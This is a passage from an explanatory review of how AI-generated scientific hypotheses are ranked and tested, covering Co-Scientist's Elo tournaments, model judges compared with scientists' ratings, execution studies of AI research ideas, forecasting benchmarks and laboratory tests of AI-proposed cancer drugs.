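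When few hypotheses are true, most pairs give even a good judge no true hypothesis to choose. At a base rate of 5%, both hypotheses in a random pair are false about 90% of the time. If the judge picks the true hypothesis in 80% of the matches between a true one and a false one, the winner of a random match is true 7.9% of the time, up from 5%. Further matches raise this figure only if the judge does not keep making the same mistakes.

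A judge may repeatedly make mistakes by favouring whichever hypothesis it reads first. Gottweis and colleagues found that the debate format reduced this position bias compared with a simpler prompt, but they do not claim that it eliminated the bias. A judge may also reward length or fluent writing. In Co-Scientist, revision often adds detail and supporting literature, so a revised hypothesis could win because it is longer and better written, even if it is no more likely to be true. Gottweis, Weng and colleagues (2025) acknowledge in *Towards an AI co-scientist*, the preprint that preceded the journal article, that the ratings may favour attributes that do not match scientists' preferences, quality or accuracy.

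Elo ratings also assume that all hypotheses lie on one scale of strength. If the judge prefers hypothesis A to B because it is more novel, B to C because it is easier to test, and C to A because its mechanism is sounder, no set of ratings can represent those choices. Gottweis and colleagues accept that the method has such limitations but consider it a good proxy for relative ranking.

### The evidence for Co-Scientist's ranking

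The designers' largest test covers 203 research goals, mostly in biomedicine, that users entered by 3 February 2025. For each goal, they split the hypotheses into ten batches in the order they were written, then recorded the best rating in each batch and the average of its top ten. Both measures rose from the early batches to the late ones. In a smaller set of 15 goals, there was no sign of levelling off.

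The upward curve in ratings shows that the judge rated later hypotheses above earlier ones. This is circular evidence of quality, because the system wrote the later hypotheses by revising those the judge had rated highest, and its instructions included the recurring criticisms from earlier rounds. The designers point out that the system does not directly optimise the rating. Even so, the curve would look the same if the system had only become better at writing hypotheses that its judge rates highly.

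The comparison with human experts on those 15 goals has the same weakness. Seven biomedical researchers wrote the goals and supplied their own best-guess answers, which the designers entered in tournaments against Co-Scientist and five other models. Co-Scientist was rated higher than both the researchers and the other models, but its own rating system decided the matches. The designers also had four other models, two of them from OpenAI, rank Co-Scientist against the competing models. In the 2025 preprint, three of the four judges preferred Co-Scientist on 11 goals. In the journal article, all four preferred it on 15 goals. Using other companies' models makes the comparison less circular, but the judges are all language models and may favor the same kinds of answers.

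The researchers who wrote 11 of the goals ranked four unlabelled answers to each, one each from Co-Scientist, two Gemini 2.0 models and OpenAI's o1. Co-Scientist had the best mean rank (2.36, where 1 is best and 4 is worst) and the highest mean scores for novelty (3.64 out of 5) and impact (3.09).

The mean rank of 2.36 was the best of the group, but it is close to the 2.5 expected from random placement. Over 11 goals, chance alone would produce a mean this low or lower about 40% of the time. The article's error bars for these results show "probable errors", which are much narrower than the 95% intervals it uses for the ratings. Gottweis and colleagues say that the evaluation is too small for reliable conclusions and that the scores are subjective.

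The best evidence for the ranking comes from questions with known answers. For the preprint, the designers gave Co-Scientist questions from GPQA Diamond, a very difficult multiple-choice test in biology, physics and chemistry, and treated each question as a research goal. They grouped the responses into bands of 50 Elo points and calculated the share of correct answers in each band. Because some questions are easier than others, they also measured Gemini 2.0's accuracy without the tournament by having it answer each question 32 times. Accuracy tended to rise with the rating, and the top-rated response was correct for 78.4% of the questions.

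The answer key is independent of the judge, so this test isn't circular. It shows that higher-rated answers can be more likely to be right. But the judge still ranked a wrong answer first on more than one in five questions, and experts already know the correct answer to each of these questions. By contrast, the pool of hypotheses for a research goal may not contain a true one, and the evidence needed to recognise a true hypothesis may not exist yet.

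The journal article's tests of individual agents support the same conclusion. On GPQA, using the smaller model Gemini 2.0 Flash, the reviewing agent's scores had an "area under the curve" of 0.643 without web search and 0.651 with it. This is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Search made far more difference to judgements of novelty. The agent rated the novelty of already published ideas at 6.14 out of 10 without search and 2.38 with it. Search can show an agent that an idea has already been published, but it can seldom establish whether a new idea is true.

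The rival models in all these comparisons, including o1, o3-mini and DeepSeek R1, date from early 2025 or earlier. The journal article appeared in May 2026 and mentions several newer models that could run the same system, but its comparisons use the older ones. The comparisons therefore give little indication of how Co-Scientist would perform against a current model used on its own.

### How model judges compare with thousands of scientists

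Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026) made a much larger comparison in *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science*. They collected 121,640 preprints posted after 2023, about two-thirds in biology and a fifth in medicine, with the rest in social science and chemistry. A language model summarised each paper's background and question, leaving out the answer the paper gave. In one example, the question was why loans to groups, whose members are all liable if one defaults, are repaid at higher rates than loans to similar individuals. The human hypothesis was that group members monitor each other and pressure those who fall behind.

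The team discarded summaries that came too close to revealing the authors' hypotheses and had 26 models generate hypotheses from the rest. Nineteen were ordinary chat models, five were reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, and two were research agents that search the web. Each paper's author then received five AI-generated hypotheses, chosen to differ from one another, and rated them on nine-point scales for novelty, feasibility, probability of being true and willingness to adopt the idea.

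Of the 112,101 scientists invited, 6,749 (about 6%) took part, and 5,259 of them supplied the 25,139 sets of ratings the team used. Respondents closely resembled non-respondents in career length, publications, citations and earlier work with AI, but people who agree to rate AI ideas may still view them differently from people who decline.

Bao and colleagues then had three models rate the same hypotheses by the same rubric. The models were Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek R1 and OpenAI's o4-mini Deep Research, which searches the web. No model's ratings had a correlation above 0.35 with the scientists' ratings on novelty, feasibility or probability. At 0.35, a model's ratings account for about 12% of the variation in the scientists' ratings. Search improved agreement somewhat. Showing a model the scientist's own ideas, so that it could imitate that person's perspective, also improved agreement in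 most cases but made little difference for o4-mini Deep Research.

The agreement was weak partly because the AI judges scored nearly every proposal in the upper middle of the scale, while scientists often gave very high or very low scores. Encouraging the models to use extreme scores increased the standard deviation of their ratings by only 0.33 points. A poor proposal may therefore receive about the same score as a good one.

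Co-Scientist avoids this problem by making the judge choose between two hypotheses. Bao and colleagues tested this approach too, on 5,000 pairs of hypotheses in which a scientist had rated one higher than the other. The table shows how often each judge agreed with the scientist, first when it scored the hypotheses separately and then when it chose between them.

| Judge | Method | Novelty | Feasibility | Probability |
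|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Separate scores | 30% | 36% | 43% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Direct choice | 53% | 58% | 60% |
| DeepSeek R1 | Separate scores | 41% | 40% | 48% |
| DeepSeek R1 | Direct choice | 55% | 56% | 60% |
| o4-mini Deep Research | Separate scores | 43% | 41% | 55% |
| o4-mini Deep Research | Direct choice | 61% | 59% | 61% |

When the judges scored each hypothesis separately, eight of the nine results fell below the 50% expected from guessing, apparently because the judges often gave both hypotheses the same or nearly the same score, while the scientist always had a preference. The judges did better when they chose directly between the two, but their answers changed significantly when the order of the hypotheses was swapped, or when they were asked which was worse instead of which was better. Some of the apparent gain may therefore come from the wording of the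 question.

In principle, a tournament can build a good ranking from unreliable individual verdicts. If a judge agrees with the expert 61% of the time and its errors are independent, the majority of 101 verdicts on the same pair would agree with the expert about 99% of the time. But a single model's errors are unlikely to be independent. Bao and colleagues give a formula for scientific studies with correlated errors, which can serve as a rough guide here. If the errors of n studies have a correlation of ρ, the studies are equivalent to n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones. At a correlation of 0.2, even a million verdicts would be equivalent to only about five independent ones, and a majority of five would agree with the expert about 70% of the time.

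Using AI judges from several companies may help less than expected. Bao and colleagues found no evidence that models from the same company propose more similar hypotheses than models from different companies, and they suggest that model designs and training data have largely converged. They compared the hypotheses that models generate, so it is unclear whether the same is true of the models' judgements.

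### A judge trained on expert ratings

Bao and colleagues next trained a smaller model, Qwen3-14B, on the scientists' ratings. The biology version agreed with the scientist's preference on 69% of unseen pairs for novelty, 62% for feasibility and 67% for probability. The medicine version, which had less training data, agreed on between 60% and 67%. For comparison, the researchers put agreement between human reviewers at 61%.

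The 61% figure for human agreement comes from 26,731 papers submitted to 46 conferences, many of them in machine learning. It measures how often a second reviewer agreed with the first about which of two papers was better. Those reviewers scored full papers, whereas the scientists in the survey rated short hypotheses about their own research. Bao and colleagues treat 61% as the minimum a reliable model should exceed, but exceeding it would not show that their model judges hypotheses better than a second biologist would.

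The trained model's prompt also includes the scientist's own ideas. The survey shows that scientists tended to rate hypotheses similar to their own ideas as more probable and less novel, so those ideas help predict the ratings. Some of the model's accuracy may therefore come from measuring how closely a hypothesis resembles what the scientist already thinks. That would be useful for predicting which proposals a laboratory will accept, but less useful for finding out which are true.

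Newer models may also agree better with people. In *AlphaIdeaBench* (Zhou, Yang et al., 2026), Gemini 3.7 Flash rated the novelty of 600 machine-learning papers from 1 to 5, based on their titles and abstracts. Its ratings for the novelty of the problem and of the method were within one point of scores based on reviewers' comments for 94–97% of the papers, and matched them exactly for 43–58%.

Agreement within one point is a more lenient test than a correlation. The average score was close to 3, and a judge that gave every paper a 3 would be within one point of every score from 2 to 4 without helping anyone choose between papers. The reviewers had not given numerical scores for these kinds of novelty, so Gemini 3.7 Flash had also converted their comments into the reference scores. The agreement may therefore be partly due to using the same model for both tasks, although two other models came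 within a point on 82–99% of the papers. The result is good evidence that current models can recognise roughly how new a machine-learning paper is. It doesn't contradict the survey, which tested different models on hypotheses in other fields and covered probability as well as novelty. Zhou and colleagues had no human scores to check their judge's ratings of validity and feasibility.

### Hypotheses that nothing will happen

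Model judges can only rank the hypotheses they are given, and almost none of these were null hypotheses, which claim that there is no effect, relationship or difference. Bao and colleagues used a text classifier to count null hypotheses and found that scientists seldom proposed them, and that every model, including the research agents, proposed them even less often.

The researchers attribute this to the shortage of null results in the literature that models learn from. The prompt may also have contributed, because it asked for "publishable" and novel hypotheses, which could lead a model that has learned what journals accept to avoid null claims. The comparison is still informative because scientists face the same pressure when they write papers, but an assistant asked directly why a drug would fail might do better than these figures suggest.

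In high-stakes research, the null hypothesis is often the one that would prevent harm. A team deciding whether to give drug X to patients needs someone to argue that X will not slow disease Y and to propose the test most likely to show this. If the assistant generates fifty ways X might work, the most convincing one will win the tournament without ever being compared with the possibility that none of them is right.

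Fewer published abstracts may also contain null claims. Bao and colleagues measured the share of abstracts with no null claim among 38.9 million papers in medicine and social science from 2010 to 2025. This share was falling before the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, then rose in both fields, more strongly in medicine, where AI use is higher. The researchers attribute the rise to language models. The timing fits, but a trend across whole fields can have other causes.

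### Whether experts are the right standard

All of these comparisons treat expert opinion as the correct answer, which is questionable because scientists in the survey preferred hypotheses that resembled their own. Bao and colleagues measured resemblance with a similarity score, on which identical texts score 1. A hypothesis that scored 0.2 higher was rated about 0.7 points higher for probability and 0.6 points lower for novelty. Scientists were also more willing to adopt ideas similar to their own, even after the analysis controlled for their ratings of novelty, feasibility and probability.

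The higher probability ratings may be justified, because these scientists had already tested their own hypotheses and knew the results. If the results were positive, they had good reason to think that similar ideas were true. Their greater willingness to adopt such ideas is harder to defend as a judgement of quality. Similarly, highly cited scientists were less willing to adopt the AI-generated ideas, although they did not rate them significantly worse. Researchers in medicine were the most willing to adopt them, about 8% more so than those in social science.

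The rating instructions also favoured familiar ideas, since one criterion for a probable hypothesis was that it "should be intuitive". A model judge that agreed perfectly with the scientists would have learned to favour them too.

It is also unclear how well a perfect judge could have done. Most hypotheses were rated by only one scientist, so the study can't show how often two specialists would have agreed. If two specialists' ratings had a correlation of only 0.4, even a judge that predicted the specialists' average rating exactly could reach a correlation of no more than about 0.63 with any one of them. The best model's 0.35 would then be a little over half of the achievable maximum, which is still poor but better than it first appears.

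The weak agreement shows that a model judge's ranking poorly predicts what a specialist would choose, so a team can't substitute one for the other. It doesn't prove that the scientists were right and the models wrong. Deciding which is more accurate requires the results of actual tests, and neither the survey nor Co-Scientist's expert ratings include any. When a model and a specialist favour the same hypothesis, their agreement is stronger evidence if they reached it for different reasons, for instance because the model found a relevant paper and the specialist knew how the drug behaves in patients.

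### Making a ranking checkable

A ranking is hard to prove wrong because it doesn't include the probability that the top hypothesis will succeed. To make a checkable claim, an assistant would have to state a probability for a specific result before the test, such as a 20% chance that drug X halves the growth of a named cell line at a given dose. After enough such tests, a Brier score would measure how accurate the probabilities were.

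The GPQA test shows how designers could turn ratings into probabilities, by sorting tested hypotheses into rating bands and finding what share of each band proved true. Ratings from different tournaments are not comparable, so each tournament would also need common reference points. One option is to include hypotheses that researchers have already tested but not yet published, some confirmed and some refuted, without identifying them to the system.

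If 60% of the confirmed hypotheses and 40% of the refuted ones ranked in the top half, a top-half ranking would have a likelihood ratio of 1.5. At a base rate of 5%, it would raise the probability that a hypothesis is true to about 7%. That increase might justify testing one cheap candidate before another, but it would be far too small to justify giving a drug to patients.

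## Experiments that compare predicted merit with results

A model judge and a specialist are both giving opinions when they assess an untested proposal, even if they agree closely. Two kinds of study compare such opinions with outcomes. In the first, researchers carry out the proposals and check whether the early scores match the results. This takes months, so these studies are small. In the second, researchers ask a model to predict the results of completed experiments. These tests can cover thousands of results, but their designers have to make sure that the model had no prior access to them.

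### Carrying out AI and human ideas

*The Ideation–Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025) tested whether AI ideas that experts rate highly turn into good research. The ideas came from the group's earlier study, in which 49 researchers and an assistant built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet proposed new ways of prompting language models. Expert reviewers who did not know the source of each idea scored the AI ideas higher than the human ones. For the new study, 43 researchers carried out 24 of the AI ideas and 19 of the human ideas.

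Each participant chose preferred topics from a list of seven that included coding, factuality and social bias. The team gave each person a randomly selected idea from those topics, without saying where it came from. Participants had three months, worked for 103 hours on average, and handed in their code and a four-page paper. A panel of 58 reviewers, who also did not know the source, scored the results on a form that closely matched the earlier one. Each project received four or five reviews.

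Participants could change experimental details, such as the datasets or comparison methods, but not the proposed method, and the team reviewed every change. AI ideas needed 3.1 changes on average and human ideas 2.9. The team dropped one project because the idea was so vague that the participant had to invent the method.

| Mean score (1–10) | AI, before | AI, after | Human, before | Human, after |
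|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 5.78 | 4.73 | 4.91 | 4.90 |
| Excitement | 5.65 | 3.90 | 4.40 | 4.48 |
| Effectiveness | 6.00 | 4.13 | 4.83 | 4.78 |
| Overall | 5.38 | 3.41 | 4.60 | 3.97 |

After execution, scores for AI ideas fell by 1.05 points on novelty, 1.76 on excitement and 1.88 on effectiveness, which is how well the method performs against existing ones. Scores for human ideas barely changed on these three measures, though their overall score fell by 0.63. The AI ideas had a statistically significant lead on every measure before execution and trailed on every measure afterwards. None of the differences after execution is significant when each idea counts as one data point. Most are significant when each of the 181 reviews counts separately, but reviews of the same project are not independent.

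Scores fell significantly more for AI ideas than for human ideas on all four measures (p = 0.003 for effectiveness). The study therefore shows that the AI ideas lost their apparent advantage, but it is only weak evidence that the human ideas were better. Neither group did especially well. On the final form, the average effectiveness score for each group was between 3 (mostly on par with existing methods) and 5 (mixed results).

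The early scores were also poor predictors of which ideas within each group would turn out better. The correlation between effectiveness scores before and after execution was 0.17 for AI ideas and 0.02 for human ideas. For excitement among AI ideas it was −0.32, so the proposals that reviewers initially found most exciting tended, if anything, to score lower on excitement after execution. With 24 ideas, these estimates are very rough. For effectiveness, the data are compatible with a true correlation of 0.5 or a slightly negative one.

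### What random assignment adds

Evidence for AI-generated ideas often consists of a few that worked. These examples show that AI ideas can succeed, but not how many others failed or whether human ideas would have done as well with the same effort. The best researchers may also have chosen the most promising ideas. Si and colleagues counted every completed project, included human ideas for comparison, and assigned ideas to participants. A systematic difference in results is therefore much more likely to come from the ideas than from the people who carried them out. Reviewers also gave projects based on AI and human ideas the same average score for code quality and nearly the same for faithfulness to the original idea.

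Randomising the 43 projects still left some differences between the groups. Participants with AI ideas spent less time on them than the other group did (94 hours against 113) but were somewhat more familiar with the topic. Of the 66 people who started, 23 did not finish, which could bias the comparison if people in one group gave up on unpromising ideas more readily. All but one, who had a vague idea, left for personal reasons.

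Participants replaced human raters with automatic scoring in six of the AI ideas, but this does not explain the fall in the AI scores, which was slightly larger when the team left those ideas out. The proposals had called for studies with expert or native-speaker raters, which would have taken too long or cost too much. One idea had excited an early reviewer because it included an analysis with native speakers, and a later reviewer criticised the paper for not having one.

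The reviewers' comments suggest another cause. Before execution, reviewers often assumed that the method would work and judged how interesting it would be if it did. Afterwards they could see weak results, missing comparisons and high computing costs. That explains why early scores are unreliable, but not why only the AI ideas lost so much, since reviewers made the same assumptions about human ideas. Perhaps language models are better at writing proposals that appeal to reviewers than at designing methods that work. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (Li and Chen, 2026) reports that in 10 of 26 pairs, a judge that read only the text preferred an untested rewrite of an idea to the version its authors had carried out.

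The study covers only prompting methods for language models, where an idea needs no laboratory and takes about a hundred hours to test, and it used a model from 2024. Some work with newer models replaces the human participants with an AI system. In *Scientist World* (2026), three versions of an idea-generating model each produced ten ideas, one for each of ten papers, and GPT-5.6 Sol carried out all 30. Average scores rose from the untrained version to the one trained on examples, and again after reinforcement learning. This suggests that training can improve how well ideas work, but the experiment had no human ideas for comparison.

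Using an AI system to carry out ideas also makes it harder to tell a bad idea from a bad attempt. *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* (2026) compared how often different models could execute the same ideas from Claude 4.5 Sonnet. On one task, Claude successfully executed 84% of them and GPT-5 executed 42%.

### Keeping the answers away from the model

If an experiment's results were in a model's training data, the model may reproduce them instead of predicting them. A high score on a prediction test is then weak evidence of how well the model can judge new hypotheses. Test designers have dealt with this problem in several ways.

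These experiments usually use results published after the model's training cutoff, the date its training data ends. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models could predict which of two AI research ideas had performed better on a set of standard tests. In each of their 1,585 test pairs, at least one idea appeared after 1 June 2024, the cutoff they give for their main model, GPT-4.1. The model could search the literature, but only for papers published before that date. As a further check, they used unpublished projects.

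In *SciPredict*, Sehwag, Lau and colleagues (2026) drew 405 questions in physics, chemistry and biology from papers published after 31 March 2025 and switched off web search. Each question describes an experiment and asks for its outcome as a multiple-choice answer, a number or a short explanation. The cutoff date needs updating as models change, since a newer model may have been trained on the papers.

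Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI*, instead sorted 4,760 scientific advances for each model by whether they became public before or after that model's cutoff. Because a result may circulate as a preprint long before a journal publishes it, they used the earliest date they could find in several databases. Comparing the two groups also gives an idea of how much memory helps. GPT-5.4 chose the correct method behind an advance 79.2% of the time for advances after its cutoff, only 3.8 percentage points lower than for earlier ones.

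Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*, built 96,000 biological hypotheses from large datasets. A typical hypothesis states that a certain drug reduces the activity of a certain gene in a certain line of cancer cells. The model sees up to 16 related results, for example from similar drugs or other cells, and gives the probability that the hypothesis is true. The researchers removed the result that directly tests the hypothesis from the prompt and searched for exact copies, but the result may still be in the model's training data because the hypotheses come from published results.

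### How a model that says yes can score 80%

In social science, Cicek, Ulu and colleagues (2025), in *Unstable Intelligence*, took 719 hypotheses from 127 open-access articles in marketing and management journals. They asked ChatGPT ten times whether each was true or false and compared its answers with the published findings. GPT-3.5 was right 76.5% of the time in 2024, and GPT-5 mini 80% in 2025. But accuracy on hypotheses that the studies had not supported was only 13.6% in 2024 and 16.4% in 2025, which means GPT-5 mini called about five out of six of them true.

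Both 2025 figures can be correct only if the studies supported at least 76% of the hypotheses. With a smaller share, GPT-5 mini could not have reached 80% accuracy overall, even if it had been right about every supported hypothesis. A model that answered "true" every time would therefore have scored at least 76%.

If the studies supported 80% of the hypotheses, GPT-5 mini must have correctly classified about 96% of the supported ones. The table shows how it would score with the same error rates on sets with fewer supported hypotheses.

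| Share of hypotheses supported | Accuracy of GPT-5 mini | Accuracy of always answering "true" |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 80% | 80% |
| 50% | 56% | 50% |
| 20% | 32% | 20% |
| 5% | 20% | 5% |

The model distinguishes supported from unsupported hypotheses equally well in every row, and only the mix of hypotheses changes. In the last row, a "true" answer would raise the probability that a hypothesis is supported only from 5% to 5.7%. Journals publish mostly supported hypotheses, but an assistant's untested proposals may well include many more false ones, so the 80% figure gives almost no reason to trust the model's approval of a new proposal.

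Cicek and colleagues adjust for chance, which lowers the 80% to 60%, but their adjustment assumes that guessing by chance means flipping a coin. They name Cohen's kappa as their measure, which normally accounts for how often each answer occurs. If 80% of the hypotheses were supported, kappa would be about 0.16, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

They also recommend asking the same question several times to expose unreliable answers, but this would miss most of the errors. GPT-5 mini was right all ten times for 72.9% of the hypotheses and wrong all ten times for 13.9%, so when its ten answers agreed, they were wrong 16% of the time.

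The study has other weaknesses. It describes no safeguard against the model having been trained on the articles, which date from 2021 onwards. Such training should have improved the model's answers, so it is unlikely to explain the poor results on unsupported hypotheses. GPT-5 mini was a small model, and a larger one might more often predict that a hypothesis would not be supported. As Cicek and colleagues acknowledge, an unsupported hypothesis is not necessarily false, because a study can miss a real effect.

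Other tests make it harder to score well by always giving the same answer. Igoe and colleagues made half of their hypotheses true. Wen and colleagues asked models to choose between two ideas, then swapped the order and counted the answer as wrong if the choice changed. Models also differ in which answer they favour. Wu and colleagues asked six models whether specific advances would happen by a given date. GPT-5.4 tended to answer "yes", while most of the others tended to answer "no". All six scored close to the 50% expected from guessing, and always answering "no" would have scored 57%.

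### Where trained predictors beat experts

The clearest case of a model outperforming experts comes from AI research. Wen and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on the outcomes of 6,000 earlier pairs of ideas and gave it a tool for searching the literature. On 45 pairs about language models, it picked the better idea 64.4% of the time. Panels of five specialists, deciding by majority vote, were right 48.9% of the time. Choosing the best specialist on each topic after the results were known raised the specialists' accuracy only to 60%. Unlike the trained model, the specialists seem to have been misled by mathematically complex ideas that did not work.

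The difference between 64.4% and 48.9% is only seven pairs, so its size is uncertain. The model's accuracy on the full test set, which gives a firmer estimate, was 77%. This accuracy came from training, because GPT-4.1 scored about 52% without it, and other leading models of the time also did little better than guessing. The trained model may still depend partly on superficial features. Wen and colleagues identified 289 features that it might favour, such as a focus on a specialised task. Averaged across these features, its accuracy was 81.3% on pairs where the winning idea had the feature and 68.5% on the rest.

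The test on unpublished projects used ideas that recruited researchers had carried out, about half of them written by an AI system. The trained model predicted whether each new method would beat an existing one and was right in 21 of 33 cases (63.6%). Random guessing would get at least 21 right about 8% of the time. The result is far from conclusive, but it is encouraging because these projects can't have been in the model's training data.

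Experts did as well as the models, or better, in two broader comparisons. On the questions in *SciPredict*, 15 models scored between 14% and 26%, while specialists scored about 20% on questions in their own subfields. Guessing on the multiple-choice questions alone would earn roughly 10–13% of the total, so the weakest models had hardly any ability to predict results. Wu and colleagues gave people and GPT-4o the same background material on 100 advances in AI. People correctly judged whether an advance would happen 73% of the time, compared with 52.5% for GPT-4o. However, many of the advances were already public when people took part. They had to skip any they recognised, but some may have remembered more than they realised. GPT-4o is also an old model, so the result may not apply to current ones.

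An earlier neuroscience study, published in 2025, reported that language models predicted results better than experts. Wen and colleagues consider that task much easier, because the model only had to tell a real abstract from a copy with altered results. Even a small model trained for the task scored above 80%.

A model therefore seems most likely to beat experts when it can learn from thousands of past outcomes of the same kind. In biology, Igoe and colleagues trained a much smaller model, Ibis0, which separated true hypotheses from false ones better than Claude Opus 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. When they trained a version on two kinds of biological data and tested it on a third, its probabilities remained about right on average, but it lost much of its ability to tell which hypotheses were true. Training on cell experiments may therefore do little to help a model predict which drugs will work in patients,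 and there are far fewer patient outcomes to learn from.

### Whether confidence tracks accuracy

A model that is right only a quarter of the time could still be useful if its ratings showed which predictions were likely to be correct. Sehwag and colleagues asked models and specialists to rate, from 1 to 5, how feasible it was to predict each result without running the experiment. Specialists' accuracy rose from about 5% on the questions they rated least feasible to about 80% on those they rated most feasible. The models' accuracy stayed near 20% whatever rating they gave. Their confidence ratings were no better at identifying correct answers, and they often rated their confidence in wrong answers at 4 or 5.

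Wu and colleagues found that calibration, measured as the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy, depends on what a model has to predict. The gap was 2 to 3 percentage points when GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose the method behind an advance. When the models predicted whether an advance would happen, every model was overconfident, by 16 to 31 points. In the question about methods, the advance is known to have happened, whereas a scientist considering a new proposal does not know whether anyone will succeed. A model that is well calibrated on plausible mechanisms may therefore be poorly calibrated on whether a hypothesis is true.

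In the tests by Igoe and colleagues, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol made the opposite error and gave probabilities that were generally too low. They gave true hypotheses higher probabilities than false ones about three times in four, but because the probabilities were too low, their Brier scores were no better than the 0.25 they would have received by answering 50% every time.

Part of this underconfidence may come from the design of the test. Igoe and colleagues made half of the hypotheses true, but the original datasets were not balanced. Giving a low probability that any particular drug affects any particular gene may be sensible in general but too low for this test. Telling the models to assume a 50% base rate improved their calibration a little but made their rankings worse. Adjusting the probabilities afterwards worked better but requires hypotheses whose outcomes are already known.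 The models' estimates also tended to change too much with each new piece of evidence.

The direction of the error therefore varies, so a simple rule such as halving every stated probability would make some forecasts worse. People may be better than the models at judging when a forecast is worth using. In the *SciPredict* tests, the models were more accurate on questions that specialists had rated as more feasible to predict, but the models' own feasibility ratings did not indicate when they were likely to be right.

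## Laboratory tests of AI-proposed treatments and mechanisms

Forecasting tests rely on completed experiments, but a new proposal needs a new laboratory test. Several groups have now tested drugs, drug targets and biological mechanisms proposed by AI systems, mostly in cells grown in dishes, which give results within days or weeks. How much a success means depends on how many proposals the system produced, who picked the ones to test, what the researchers compared them with, and what they measured.

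### Single drugs against leukaemia

Gottweis and colleagues, who designed Co-Scientist, tested its drug proposals for acute myeloid leukaemia, an aggressive blood cancer. They showed oncologists the 30 top-ranked drugs, and the oncologists chose five, favouring drugs that act on several disease pathways. Three of the five (binimetinib, pacritinib and cerivastatin) reduced the viability of leukaemia cells. Dimethyl fumarate did not, and neither did pravastatin, a cholesterol-lowering drug in the same class as cerivastatin. Some evidence already supported the three successful drugs, so this round mainly tested whether Co-Scientist and the oncologists together could pick promising drugs from the literature.

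Such tests usually measure potency by the half-maximal inhibitory concentration (IC50), the concentration at which a drug produces half of its maximum effect on the cells. A lower IC50 means a more potent drug. Binimetinib, which doctors already use against melanoma, had an IC50 as low as 2 nanomolar (nM) in every leukaemia line except NOMO-1. Its IC50 was much higher in TK6, the control line of non-leukaemic blood cells.

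Despite that potency, binimetinib had shown limited efficacy in an earlier phase II trial, which is a first test of whether a drug works in people. Doctors in that trial gave it alone to heavily pretreated patients whose leukaemia carried mutations in RAS genes. Co-Scientist proposed giving it to newly diagnosed patients without checking their mutations, because it might change how untreated leukaemia responds to standard chemotherapy. The trial didn't test this hypothesis, which could be right. The cell experiment didn't test it either, because the researchers used binimetinib alone on established cell lines.

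Gottweis and colleagues later asked Co-Scientist to match binimetinib to a group of patients. It picked frail, heavily pretreated people with leukaemia because the body breaks down the drug by a route that avoids dangerous interactions with common antifungal drugs. The researchers present this as a success. The point about metabolism may be correct, but avoiding an interaction does not make the drug effective, and the trial had disappointing results in heavily pretreated patients.

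In a second, harder round, Co-Scientist had to rank candidates with no previous preclinical evidence in this leukaemia, without expert feedback or gene-dependency data. Specialists chose three from the top of the list: KIRA6, nanvuranlat and leflunomide. Only KIRA6 had a clear effect, and its strength varied greatly between cell lines.

| Cell line | IC50 of KIRA6 | Sensitivity compared with the control |
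|---|---|---|
| KG-1a (leukaemia) | 10 nM | 18 times as sensitive |
| NOMO-1 (leukaemia) | 144 nM | 1.25 times as sensitive |
| TK6 (non-leukaemia control) | 180 nM | |
| HL-60 (leukaemia) | 870 nM | about a fifth as sensitive |
| MOLM-13 (leukaemia) | 1,750 nM | about a tenth as sensitive |

Gottweis and colleagues emphasise the 18-fold gap between KG-1a and the TK6 control cells, which they call a promising therapeutic window. But in two of the other three leukaemia lines, a dose with half its maximum effect on the leukaemia cells would have a greater effect on the control cells. They suggest that KIRA6 works best on primitive, stem-like leukaemia cells such as KG-1a. They may be right, but KG-1a differs from the other lines in many ways, and one sensitive line isn't enough to tell which difference matters. TK6 is also only one kind of healthy cell, and the drug could harm many others in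 a patient.

The count of one success in three also depends on the choice of cell line. Gottweis and colleagues report weak results for nanvuranlat and leflunomide in MOLM-13 cells, the line least sensitive to KIRA6. KIRA6 would have looked weak too if they had judged it by MOLM-13 alone.

### Combinations of drugs

Two drugs are synergistic if their combined effect is greater than expected from their separate effects, so the result depends heavily on how the expected effect is calculated. Suppose drug A alone kills 40% of the cells and drug B alone kills 30%. Under the "highest single agent" (HSA) rule, the pair is synergistic if it kills more than 40%. Under the Bliss rule, which assumes that the drugs act independently, the pair must kill more than 58%, since A leaves 60% of the cells alive and B kills 30% of those. If these two drugs don't interact, they would therefore show 18 percentage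 points of synergy under HSA and none under Bliss.

Abdel-Rehim, Zenil and colleagues (2025), in *Scientific hypothesis generation by large language models*, used the more lenient HSA rule to test drug pairs proposed by GPT-4 against breast cancer. They asked GPT-4 for pairs of affordable drugs, with at least one non-cancer drug in each pair, that would harm the breast cancer line MCF7 but spare MCF10A, a line of non-cancerous breast cells. GPT-4 proposed 12 pairs, and the team tested all of them rather than selecting among them. They found none of the pairs in the cancer literature, although researchers had tested several of the drugs individually on MCF7.

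Five of the 12 pairs had positive synergy scores in MCF7 cells, and three scored above both positive controls, which were pairs of standard breast cancer drugs. Those three were itraconazole with atenolol (4.83), simvastatin with disulfiram (3.29) and dipyridamole with mebendazole (2.49). The higher-scoring control pair, doxorubicin with cyclophosphamide, scored 1.02.

That control was easy to beat. Cyclophosphamide alone unsurprisingly had no significant effect on either cell line, because the liver has to convert it into its active form. Without liver cells in the dish, the pair is little more than doxorubicin alone and is very unlikely to show synergy. The other control pair, fulvestrant with palbociclib, scored −2.59, lower than nine of GPT-4's 12 pairs. GPT-4 had chosen both controls, and Abdel-Rehim and colleagues concede that it might have been wiser to choose them themselves.

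The team then gave GPT-4 a summary of the results and asked for more drug pairs. Three of its four new pairs had positive scores. Disulfiram, which was highly toxic to MCF7 cells on its own, was in two of those three, so GPT-4 may have reused the strongest drug. When asked a third time, GPT-4 proposed three more pairs, one of which had already failed in the first round.

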